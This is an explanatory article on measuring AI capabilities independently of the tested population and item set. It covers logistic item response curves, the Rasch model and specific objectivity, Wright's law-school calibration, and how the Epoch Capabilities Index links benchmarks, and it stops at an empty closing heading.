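# Population-independent measurement of AI capabilities and extrapolation beyond the tested range

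## What a capability score depends on

Population-independent measurement of AI capabilities is the attempt to assign an AI system a level of ability that does not change when other systems join or leave the comparison. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of measuring mental traits, where a pupil's result should describe the pupil rather than the class or the exam paper. AI developers mostly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Here, "item" means a single task or question, and "system" means whatever takes the test, whether a person or an AI model with its tools.

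Most benchmarks report the share of items a system solved, which depends on the items as well as the system. Readers often treat it as a fact about the system alone. Kearns (2026), in an Oxford master's thesis, describes how a language model that does well on a mathematics benchmark gets credit for a general ability to reason mathematically. That is much more than the score supports. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That average alone is not enough to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem from the examination, even if the problem is known to be one of the easiest or hardest. It is also a poor predictor of how the model will do on other mathematics benchmarks.

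### Performance and ability

A system's performance is the share of items it solves on a particular test, so it depends on both the system and the mix of items. Ability is a property of the system alone. It is estimated as a position on a scale of difficulty, usually the difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy on one benchmark's mix of items from a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts success across tasks.

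The link between the two is a curve. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate abilities and difficulties from patterns of right and wrong answers, commonly uses the logistic formula

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where P is the probability of success and a sets how steeply P changes. When ability equals difficulty the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half. For a single system, P falls in an S-shape as difficulty rises, and this is the system's characteristic curve. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, point out that ability and difficulty must lie on one scale because the formula subtracts one from the other: a system of ability 4 has an even chance on an item of difficulty 4. Their fuller version adds a term for lucky guesses. On a four-option multiple-choice question, blind guessing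 succeeds a quarter of the time, and the chance at the point where ability meets difficulty rises from 50% to 62.5%.

Take a system of ability 4, with a = 2.2, and items of three difficulties: easy (3), medium (4) and hard (5). The formula gives success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%. A test with 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard items yields

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 70%.

Reverse the mix, to 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard, and the same system gets

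0.1 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

Performance has fallen by 40 points. The curve is the same, and so is the point where it crosses 50%.

Zhou and colleagues show the effect on real data from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They ran it on 3,785 items whose largest demand was knowledge of natural science, and used a written rubric to give each item a level. The model solved 62% of the items, and its fitted curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 items, the average would drop below 40%, but the success rate within each level would not change. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability would remain 4.3. Strictly, this holds only if the success rates follow a logistic curve. In their 2026 version in *Nature*, they fit the curve to individual items rather than to the average for each level, so levels with more items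 have more influence on it, and the crossing point can shift a little if the true success rates deviate from the logistic formula.

The distinction between score and ability makes almost no difference when all systems answer the same questions. In 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) compared average scores with abilities from the simplest item response model on one data set. The two correlated at 0.99 and ranked the language models identically. When the questions differ, average scores can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second system has ability 5 and the same steepness. It scores about 67% on the harder of the two tests above, which looks worse than the weaker system's 70% on the easier one. Real rankings are vulnerable to this error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that leaderboards for AI agents rank by mean accuracy, possibly over different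 task sets and different scaffolds (the software that lets a model act).

The mix of items also limits how much a test can reveal. The slope of P with respect to ability is a × P × (1 − P), which is largest at P = 0.5. With a = 2.2, a gain of 0.1 in ability adds about 5.5 percentage points on an item that the system solves half the time, about 2 points on one it solves 90% of the time, and 0.2 points at 99%. For this reason, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) observes, items far below the level of the best current systems no longer separate them, and neither do items that every system fails. As systems improve, harder items become the informative ones.

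### Other systems and human yardsticks

A score can also change when the items and the system's answers stay the same. Suppose a system outscores 16 of the 20 others in a pool, which puts it at the 80th percentile. If 20 stronger systems then join the pool, the original system outscores 16 of 40 and falls to the 40th percentile.

Win rates also depend on which models are compared. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses a case in which one model trains for a benchmark and overtakes another. The overtaken model's measured score stays the same, but its win rate falls. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, built the *HUMAINE* leaderboard from people's preferences between models. A model's score is the number of points it would be expected to earn in a round robin, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 27 models the maximum is 26, so a score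 of 20 means something different once a 28th model is added.

Statistical modelling reduces this dependence but does not always remove it. Many preference leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B))). This is the same logistic curve, with a rival in place of the item. If one number per model were enough to give these chances, adding a third model would not change the estimated gap between A and B, apart from sampling error. Real votes do not fit this assumption exactly. If A beats C more often than their overall strengths imply, including C can raise A's score relative to B's. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, looked for such effects in more than 100,000 human votes from the leaderboard LMArena. When they left out whole families of models and recomputed the ranking, the ranks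 of other models changed.

Fitted abilities generally have the same weakness. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that all their indicators may change when the set of systems or the set of problems changes. However, Georg Rasch showed that one special model avoids this under strict conditions.

Third, a score depends on which people are used to set the difficulty scale. *The Benchmark Ceiling* orders items by the chance that a competent human expert answers correctly at the first attempt, so the order depends on who counts as a competent expert. Suppose 90% of physics graduates solve an item, but only 5% of adults in general do. If difficulty is the natural logarithm of the odds of failure, the item's difficulty is −2.2 for the graduates and +2.9 for adults in general. A shift of 5.1 units for every item would be harmless because only the zero point would move, as between Celsius and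 kelvin. But a question about pensions would shift far less than one about quantum mechanics, so changing the human group also changes which items count as hard.

People often confuse these three dependences. A score is item-independent if a different set of items would give the same value, apart from sampling error. It is population-independent, or "non-populational" in Zhou and colleagues' wording, if adding or removing other systems leaves it unchanged. Neither term covers dependence on the choice of human group.

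| Score | Depends on the items? | Depends on the other systems? | Depends on a human group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items solved, fixed answer key | Yes | No | No |
| Percentile among the tested systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Percentile within a sample of people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Points against all rivals, from human votes | Yes, through the prompts | Yes | Yes, through the voters |
| 50% point on a scale with difficulties set in advance | No, if one curve fits all the items | No, if no systems helped to set them | Only if people's results set them |

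The plain percentage in the first row is already population-independent. It is harder to make a score both population-independent and item-independent on a scale that is still meaningful. Zhou and colleagues try to do this with rubrics that rate each item by its content.

### The tested range and the steps beyond it

The tested range is the set of difficulties and combinations of demands that the test items cover. For the Llama curve above, it runs from level 2 to level 5 because the battery had no suitable items below level 2. If a test contains long, easy documents and short, hard proofs but no long, hard proofs, then a long, hard proof is outside the tested range, even though the test includes other items that are as long and others that are as hard.

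Many benchmarks test only a narrow range of demands. Zhou and colleagues found this when they rated the reasoning demands of a series of well-known "reasoning" benchmarks. Ability estimates from these benchmarks therefore extrapolate poorly to harder or easier problems. Extrapolation here means any claim about success on items outside the tested range.

The least risky use of a curve is to predict success on a new item inside the tested range. The system with ability 4 should succeed on a new item of difficulty 4.5 about 25% of the time, and results on both easier and harder items constrain that estimate.

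Predicting success on a harder item of the same kind is riskier. At difficulty 6 the formula gives a 1.2% chance of success, but there are no results at that difficulty to check it against. Another curve, which levels off at 5% because some answers can be guessed, can pass within about two percentage points of all three measured rates (90%, 50% and 10%) and give a chance of nearly 6%. The measurements barely distinguish the two curves, but the curves' predictions at difficulty 6 differ by a factor of more than four.

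The largest risk comes from items of a different kind from those tested, because the scale may omit what makes them hard. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2. They predict that it will fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item requires level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. A test whose items never required more than level 1 on that scale would not have revealed this weakness.

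It is not always obvious which of these steps an evaluator is taking. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues made puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi harder by adding discs, and attributed the eventual collapse in AI systems' success to a failure of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated the reasoning demands of the same puzzles as moderate, at roughly levels 2 to 4. They attribute the drop mainly to volume, a demand based on how long a competent person would need. On that reading, the larger puzzles were mainly longer, though they looked like harder items of the same kind.

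The pace of AI development makes such steps hard to avoid. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that any benchmark whose difficulty is based on humans or on current AI systems either becomes circular or soon saturates. This has happened to several versions of ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, which then had to be completely redesigned. Estimating difficulty from a pool of systems does not solve the problem, because it cannot predict how hard an item is before any system has solved it. Two systems released a year apart may therefore be tested on entirely different items and compared with entirely different systems. The number of underlying abilities that analysts find can also change with the pool. Zhou and colleagues report that one factor analysis of language models found three abilities, while another, a few months later, found a single general one.

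AI systems are also used more broadly than before. The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' test battery, observes that an average score assumes that test conditions match those of deployment. That was often reasonable for a system built for one job, but a general-purpose model meets tasks that no fixed benchmark represents. An evaluator can reweight known success rates to fit a new mix of tasks, but reweighting doesn't provide results for items that nobody tested.

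Independence does not guarantee safe extrapolation. A procedure that gave every system an ability of 4 would be independent of items, other systems and people, but it would predict nothing. The Llama estimate of 4.3 is far better and does not depend on any other model's results, but it was made without any items above level 5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions could suffer if the demands in the battery are far above or below a system's abilities. Independence also does not protect against a change in how the system runs. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that prompts and sampling settings shift AI results systematically, whereas theories made for people treat such deviations as random noise.

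A scale that depends on its population can still predict well on data like the data it was fitted to. Stanford CRFM estimated abilities for 183 language models and difficulties for more than 78,000 questions, then predicted whether answers left out of the fit were right. The predictions had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. This was the least risky kind of prediction, because the left-out answers came from the same 22 data sets as the rest.

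## How the Rasch model separates test-takers from test items

Psychologists wanted scales that did not depend on the population tested long before they had a model that provided them. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist of the 1920s, compared a mental test to a yardstick. Nobody could fully trust a yardstick that measured differently for a rug, a picture and a piece of paper. raschmeas.info (2014), a site about Georg Rasch's methods, presents this as the problem that Rasch later solved. Thurstone also held that a statement's position on an attitude scale should not depend on the opinions of any individual or group. Stenner (1990) notes in *Objectivity* that Jane Loevinger proposed a similar criterion in 1947.

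Thurstone partly solved this problem by assuming that ability follows a normal distribution within each school grade and expressing an item's difficulty as a number of standard deviations from the grade's mean. If two grades have taken the same items, each item must sit at the same point on the scale for both, which fixes the second grade's mean and standard deviation relative to the first. *Thorndike, Thurstone, and Rasch* (Engelhard, 1984) applies the method to a language test from 1916. With the seventh grade's mean set at 5.66 and its standard deviation at 1.22, the eighth grade's are 6.09 and 1.32. One item lay 1.19 standard deviations below the eighth-grade mean, so its difficulty calculated from that grade was 6.09 − 1.19 × 1.32 = 4.52. On these data, Thurstone's difficulties correlated at 0.999 with those from Rasch's later method. But the data were well behaved, and Thurstone's method,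 unlike Rasch's, requires ability to be normally distributed within each grade.

Benjamin Wright brought Rasch's ideas to the University of Chicago. In a 1967 conference talk, *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, he called the measurements then in use "no damn good", partly because a person's percentile changes with the comparison group. He wanted estimates of item difficulty that do not depend on who took the items, and estimates of ability that do not depend on which items a person took.

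### Specific objectivity

Rasch encountered the problem in 1951, when the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted a study of 125 young adults who had struggled with reading at school. Their teachers had given them harder texts as they improved, so the early and late results came from different tests. To make results from different texts comparable, Rasch had about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three of the texts. He modelled the number of words a child misread with a formula that multiplied a number for the child by a number for the text.

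In 1959 Rasch explained the model to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, using reading speed as the example. Among people who read exactly 100 words in total across two timed texts, the chance that 55 of the words come from the first text depends on how easy the two texts are relative to each other. The reader's own speed drops out of the formula, which astonished Frisch. In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch (1977) recalls that he realised only some days later that this was the important part, and asked which other models share the property.

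By 1961, Rasch had turned this property into a set of requirements in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*. A comparison of two people should not depend on which items from a given class they took, or on who else took part. A comparison of two items should not depend on who answered them, or on which other items were in the test. Rasch called such comparisons specifically objective. Scales that meet these requirements are both item-independent and population-independent.

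The word "specific" limits a comparison to a particular class of objects and conditions. Rasch illustrates this with two ashtrays dropped from six heights. Both survive the two lowest drops and both break at the two highest, but only the heavy one survives the two in the middle. The heavy one is therefore at least as solid at all six heights, but more solid only at the middle two. Even the "at least as solid" comparison has support only for these ashtrays and these drops, and it might fail for hammer blows. Similarly, an objective comparison of two readers on one class of texts does not extend to poetry or legal contracts unless they belong to that class.

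### How ability cancels

For items marked right or wrong, the Rasch model is the usual logistic curve with the slope, a, set to 1 for every item. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), are then exp(ability − difficulty). The model also assumes that responses are independent for a person of given ability, so success on one item does not change the chance of success on another.

Suppose a person takes two items with difficulties d1 and d2. The probability of solving only the first is P1 × (1 − P2), and the probability of solving only the second is (1 − P1) × P2. Dividing one by the other gives

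odds on item 1 / odds on item 2 = exp(ability − d1) / exp(ability − d2) = exp(d2 − d1).

Ability appears once above the line and once below, so it cancels. Among people who solve exactly one of the two items, the share who solve the first is therefore

1 / (1 + exp(−(d2 − d1))).

If two items have difficulties 0 and 1, a person of ability 0 solves exactly one of them half the time. A person of ability 4 does so only 6% of the time, because they usually solve both. But when either person solves exactly one, it is the easier item 73% of the time.

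The Rasch model lets us estimate the gap in difficulty between two items without knowing anyone's ability. Suppose 146 people solve only the first item and 54 solve only the second. The estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 146/54, or 0.99. People who solve both items or neither do not affect the estimate, because their results do not indicate which item is harder.

### The raw score and conditional maximum likelihood

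The argument extends to a test of any length. Multiply the probabilities of a person's right and wrong answers together, and the result is

exp(score × ability − sum of the difficulties of the solved items) / D,

where D is the product of (1 + exp(ability − difficulty)) over all the items. Ability appears in D and in the term "score × ability", and both are the same for every pattern of answers with the same score. So among people with the same score, the probabilities of the different patterns depend only on the difficulties.

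If three items have difficulties 0, 1 and 2, the model predicts that among people who solve exactly one, 67% solved the easiest, 24% the middle one and 9% the hardest, whatever their abilities. Once the score is known, the pattern of answers carries no further information about ability, so statisticians call the score a sufficient statistic. Two people with the same score on the same items therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one of them solved only the hardest item. That pattern should occur in 9% of people who solve exactly one item, and if it turns up much more often, the model is wrong.

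Conditional maximum likelihood uses this fact to estimate the difficulties. For each person, it takes the probability of the observed response pattern given the total score, which does not depend on the person's ability. The analyst multiplies these probabilities across people and chooses the difficulties that maximize the product. This requires no assumption about how ability is distributed. As Wright points out, the method works even if everybody in a large sample has the same score, because people with equal scores still solve different items.

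Once the difficulties are known, each score's ability estimate is the ability at which the expected number of solved items equals that score. For the three items above, a score of 1 gives an ability of about 0.2 and a score of 2 gives about 1.8. A score of 3 gives no finite estimate, which is a serious problem for measuring systems that solve every item.

Item difficulties cancel in the same way when the analysis conditions on the number of people who solved each item. Rasch also conditioned on the totals for people and items at once. If the model holds, every table of right and wrong answers with the same totals is equally probable. An analyst can therefore test the model without estimating any abilities or difficulties, by checking whether the observed table looks unusual among all the tables with those totals.

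### What unequal slopes do

Ability cancels only if the items have equal slopes. If the difficulties stay at 0 and 1 but the second item has a slope of 2, the odds on the two items are exp(ability) and exp(2 × (ability − 1)). Their ratio is exp(2 − ability), which still depends on ability.

| Ability | Share who solve the item of difficulty 0, among those who solve exactly one: slopes 1 and 1 | The same share: slopes 1 and 2 |
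|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 12% |

The two items' characteristic curves cross at ability 2, so which item is harder depends on who is tested. An analyst who sampled people of ability 0 would conclude that the second item is much harder, while one who sampled people of ability 4 would conclude the reverse. *Invariance and the Three Traditions of Measurement in the Human Sciences* (Engelhard, 2024) rules this out by definition, because on an invariant scale any person must have a better chance on an easier item than on a harder one.

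Unequal slopes are less of a problem if they are known in advance. Suppose two items have slope 1, a third has slope 2, and each solved item earns points equal to its slope. A person can then earn two points by solving both slope-1 items or by solving only the slope-2 item. The ratio of these two probabilities does not depend on ability, so the points total can serve the same purpose as the raw score in the Rasch model. In practice, analysts rarely know the slopes, so they estimate them from a particular group's answers, which makes the measurement depend on that group again.

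### Wright's law-school experiment

Wright tested the method on 976 beginning law students who had answered 48 reading-comprehension items from the Law School Admission Test. To make the trial as hard as he could, he formed one group from the 325 weakest students, who all scored 23 or lower, and another from the 303 strongest, who all scored 33 or higher. He used each group separately to build a curve converting raw scores into abilities.

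Percentiles failed because the two groups' conversions did not overlap. The weak group's covered only scores from 10 to 23, and the strong group's only scores from 33 to 46. With the Rasch model, each group produced a curve covering every score from 1 to 47, and the two curves were almost indistinguishable. Wright reported a slight systematic difference, which he attributed to the items not having been selected to fit the model.

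The agreement between the curves is impressive because the items broke several of the model's assumptions. They were multiple-choice, so test-takers could guess, their slopes differed considerably, and several items shared a passage of text. But this agreement is a weaker test than it looks, because a conversion curve depends only on the list of difficulties, not on which item has which difficulty. If two items had swapped difficulties between the weak and the strong group, the curve would have been the same.

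For abilities, Wright divided the test into its 24 easiest and 24 hardest items and scored every student on both halves.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items solved | 17.16 | 10.38 | 6.78 | 3.30 |
| Estimated ability | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.061 | 0.749 |

The gap of almost seven items nearly disappears on the ability scale. A student's two estimates could still differ substantially (the differences had a standard deviation of 0.749), but a 24-item test is imprecise. Wright therefore divided each student's difference by its expected measurement error. If measurement error were the only cause of disagreement, the results would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 1.014.

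The second figure is the better evidence. The difficulties came from the same students' answers, which guaranteed some agreement between the two averages but not the result for the spread.

Analysts now usually compare the items one by one. Linacre, in *Person-free and Item-free measurement*, gives the procedure for Winsteps, a widely used program for Rasch analysis:

1. Divide the people into a high-ability and a low-ability group, and estimate the item difficulties separately in each.
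2. Remove people with all or no items right, and items that everyone or no one in either group solved, then estimate again.
3. Plot each item's difficulty in one group against its difficulty in the other.

The points should lie along a line with a slope of 1, within bands that allow for sampling error. The line need not pass through the origin, since each analysis has its own zero. After the zeros are aligned, an item might have a difficulty of 0.5 in one group (standard error 0.10) and 0.9 in the other (standard error 0.15). The gap of 0.4 is 2.2 times its standard error of 0.18, so the item would fall just outside a 95% band. But with 48 items, two or three would fall outside by chance. The same plot can be used to compare people's abilities as estimated from the easy items and from the hard items.

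### Items that are harder for one group

Splitting test-takers by ability can miss other failures. An item shows differential item functioning if people of the same ability have different chances of solving it depending on their group. A lower success rate in one group is not enough to show this, because the groups may differ in ability. On an item of difficulty 0, the Rasch model predicts that people of ability 1 succeed 73% of the time and people of ability 0 succeed 50% of the time.

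Suppose instead that a reading item requires knowing a cricket term, which makes it one unit harder for people who have never seen the game. If the item is one unit harder than an ordinary item for cricket followers, it is two units harder for everyone else. Among people who solve exactly one of the two items, 73% of the followers and 88% of the others solve the ordinary one. If the weak and strong groups contain the same proportion of cricket followers, comparing those groups will not reveal the difference. To find it, someone has to think of dividing people by their knowledge of cricket.

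Rasch checked the reading data for one version of the problem, in which the relative difficulty of the texts changes with reading ability. He grouped the children by their total number of misreadings and checked whether the average number in each text rose in proportion to the total. A change in relative difficulty would have prevented this. Rasch reported that the data passed "beautifully". raschmeas.info's *Vb. Mean Squares; Outfit and Infit* extends the search to gender, culture, item format and item order. None of these should leave a pattern in the residuals, the differences between the observed answers and the predicted probabilities.

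The check can only find relative differences in item difficulty. If every item is one unit harder for people taking the test in a second language, the model will give them abilities one unit lower, and they cannot be distinguished from less able readers by their answers alone.

The analyst may also be unable to tell which item's difficulty differs between groups. Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in one group, and the third is one unit harder in another group. If the analyst sets the average difficulty to zero in both groups, the second group's values become −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, so all three items seem to differ. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether the third item is harder for the second group or the other two are easier. To decide, the analyst needs anchor items that are known, or at least assumed, to be equally difficult for both groups.

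### Zero and unit

Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the Rasch model's predictions, so an analyst has to choose the zero point, for instance by giving one reference item a difficulty of 0. Stenner distinguishes this "specific" objectivity, in which only the difference between two positions is independent of the sample, from the "general" objectivity of a thermometer, in which each reading is also independent of the sample. Thermometer makers can rely on a theory of heat and of how liquids expand, and the equivalent for tests would be a theory that predicts an item's difficulty from its content.

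The unit is also a convention. Fixing the slope at 1 produces a unit called the logit, and each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. On the law-school test, a score of 15 corresponds to an ability of about −1 logit and a score of 33 to about +1, so the second student's odds of success are about seven times the first's on every item. Wright, who preferred to work with the odds directly, described this as about seven times as much ability. The data support only the statement about odds, and applying the same ratio to ability is a matter of definition. On another test of the same skill, with items twice as steep, the same two students would be four logits apart and their odds would differ by a factor of 55.

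### Discarding items or adding parameters

Real items often do not fit the model. According to Engelhard, most statisticians test the model against the data and change the model if it does not fit, while Rasch treated the model as the standard and recommended building and selecting items until the data fit it. Thurstone had done something similar in practice, ignoring items that were "noticeably off the curve".

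Wright defended item selection because he saw objectivity as the purpose of the exercise. Giving each item its own slope may describe the data better, but he called it "fatal to objectivity" in the final model because the item difficulties then depend on who took the test. He argued that test makers should instead write wrong options that discourage guessing and keep the items whose slopes are similar.

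Ignoring slopes discards information about ability. When a test-taker's ability matches an item's difficulty, an item with a slope of 2 gives four times as much information as an item with a slope of 1, but the raw score counts them equally. raschmeas.info's *The Rasch Paradigm* argues that the extra information is suspect, because a steep slope shows only that an item separates high scorers from low scorers in the population that took it. The item may be picking up something other than the intended ability, such as schooling that the high scorers shared. Weighting it more heavily would then make the scores more consistent but less valid.

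Discarding items can also damage validity. Suppose the algebra items in a mathematics test fit the model and the geometry items do not. Removing the geometry items may produce an excellent invariant scale, but it will measure only algebra, and calling it a mathematics scale would be misleading. Selection also weakens the evidence for invariance. If an analyst removes every item whose difficulty changed between two groups, the remaining items will agree across those groups partly because of how they were chosen, so the analyst needs a new sample to test whether the agreement is real.

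Wright's side has the stronger case on population-independence, because estimating slopes makes the results depend on the population again. But this is no reason to prefer the Rasch model when the items that fit it leave out much of what the test was meant to cover. The choice is especially awkward for people who fit these models to AI benchmarks, because they usually work with items that others wrote.

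### Separation outside the Rasch family

Wright also made the stronger claim that, for answers marked right or wrong, the Rasch model is the only one that allows both kinds of independence. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* (Wright and Linacre, 1987) gives a short derivation. It compares two people who each answer the same item many times, dividing the number of times only the first person succeeds by the number of times only the second does. In the long run, this ratio equals the ratio of their odds of success. If it has to be the same for every item, the odds must be the product of a number for the person and a number for the item, which is the Rasch model.

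The derivation is sound, but it starts from a particular way of comparing people. Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, shows that other comparisons allow other models. Let F be any strictly increasing curve from 0 to 1, and suppose that P = F(ability − difficulty) for every item. Applying the inverse of F to a person's success probabilities on two items, and subtracting, gives

(ability − d1) − (ability − d2) = d2 − d1.

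Ability cancels out of the comparison between two items even when the curve isn't logistic. In the normal-ogive model, for example, the probability of success is F(ability − difficulty), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. On items with difficulties 0 and 1, a person of ability 0 has success probabilities of 50% and 16%, and a person of ability 2 has 98% and 84%. Applying the inverse of F gives 0 and −1 for the first person and 2 and 1 for the second. The difference is 1 for both people, which is the difference in difficulty between the items.

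Tutz calls this separability in the theoretical model, and it is a proof. Empirical separability is a further matter, because nobody observes a probability. A test yields only right and wrong answers, and the inverse of F turns these into plus and minus infinity. In the Rasch model, conditioning on the score avoids the difficulty, but for other curves the raw score is not sufficient. Tutz's solution is to replace 0 and 1 with values slightly inside them. The estimated gap between two items is then proportional to

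(number who solved only the first − number who solved only the second) / number who solved exactly one,

with a single scaling constant, chosen by how well the resulting model fits the data. In simulations with six items and 100 or 300 people, the estimates for the normal-ogive model came out close to the true difficulties.

This fraction depends on the test-takers' abilities, even though no abilities appear in it. In the normal-ogive example, when a test-taker gets exactly one of the two items right, it is the easier item 84% of the time at ability 0 and 89% of the time at ability 2. A sample with different abilities would therefore give a different fraction, even with unlimited data, and one scaling constant cannot in general correct this for every pair of items. Tutz has refuted the claim that only Rasch models can separate people from items in theory, but the Rasch model keeps an advantage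 for estimation from real answers because abilities cancel exactly in it.

Even when the test-takers' abilities cancel exactly, the choice of sample still affects how accurately the item difficulties are estimated. Tutz simulated Rasch data for 100 people and estimated the difficulties by conditional maximum likelihood. The average error was 0.231 when abilities were spread around the middle of the scale, and 0.311 when most of the people were highly able. Very able people solve nearly every item, so few of them give the mix of right and wrong answers that the method relies on. With 200 people, the errors fell to 0.154 and 0.213.

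## Scales fitted to many AI systems at once

Rasch's method requires right-or-wrong answers to individual items, and items with equal slopes. People who compare AI systems from different years usually have neither. Developers tend to publish one average score per benchmark, each system has been tested on a different handful of benchmarks, and many older benchmarks are now too easy to separate the best systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a prominent attempt to build a single scale from such data. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

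The index relies on benchmarks having some systems in common. If several systems have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. An analyst can then compare a system that took only the first with one that took only the second.

### The equation and the fit

The index treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

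expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This is the logistic curve again, with "capability" as Epoch's word for ability. Each system has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope partly reflects how widely the difficulties of the benchmark's items are spread, since a mix of very easy and very hard items makes the average climb slowly. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

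| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the table of scores, without using release dates, developers or computing power.

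The current method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution of values considered plausible before seeing any data, and updates it to favor values that fit the observed scores. The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat. The published ECI is the mean of the updated distribution, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

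The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that scores scatter around the expected score with a standard deviation of

2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score)).

If a benchmark's noise is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, the formula gives 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The scatter follows a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, so Epoch replaces a score of 0 with 0.001 and a perfect score with 0.999.

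As with the Rasch model, the data do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Epoch fits the model on a raw scale, then shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty because Epoch fixes them by definition. Every other system's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them.

A system enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization, which adjusts for factors such as the score expected from blind guessing. Systems that qualify keep their other scores, including those near 0 or 1. The rule makes sense because extreme scores give only an imprecise estimate of a system's position on the scale. *A benchmark is a sensor* quantifies this for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In a simplified version of the index,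 a score of 50% gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4.

The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the same curve but fitted it differently. They chose the single set of values that minimized the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, with a mild penalty on large values. They fixed the scale with a benchmark rather than a pair of systems, giving WinoGrande, a 2019 set of common-sense sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. Each system needed at least four benchmark scores, wherever those scores fell. The data contained 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs.

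Epoch already used the anchors at 130 and 150 when it launched the index in late 2025. It switched to a Bayesian fit in November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) justify the change by saying that the new model gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between systems. Ho and colleagues had used a more makeshift method for the 2025 error bars, moving one value at a time until the fit became 5% worse and ending the bar there.

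### Linking two benchmarks

Turning the equation around gives a system's distance from a benchmark:

capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope.

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1. A system scores 88% on A and 12% on B. The formula puts it 20 points above A and 20 points below B, so B must be about 40 points harder than A. A second system scores 95% on A and 27% on B, which puts it 29 points above A and 10 below B. This implies a gap of 39 points, close to the first estimate.

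A third system then scores 98% on A and 12% on B. It seems to be 39 points above A and 20 below B, which implies a gap of 59 between A and B. The average of the three estimates is 46.

The third system may have trained on tasks like those in A, it may really be better at whatever A tests, or it may have lacked a tool that B requires. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Because the fit has only one number for each system's capability, it can only treat the disagreement as noise and produce a compromise between the scores.

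Under the noise formula above, a score of 98% gives a much less precise estimate of a system's position than a score of 88%. The real fit therefore weights the three systems by precision instead of taking a plain average, which gives a gap of about 43. The third system still moves the result, but by 3 points instead of 6.

Real pairs of scores are similar. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on a mock version of a mathematics olympiad qualifier and at 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.1, these two scores alone would place FrontierMath 27 points above the mock qualifier in difficulty.

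Links can also form a chain, in which some systems connect A to B and others connect B to C. This is the method's main attraction, because each benchmark covers only a short stretch of the scale and the chain joins the stretches. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although one is much better than the other. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index can compare even systems that share no benchmark, and missing scores only make the estimates less certain. The method also takes little extra work, since it reuses existing results.

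### Why scores move when the data change

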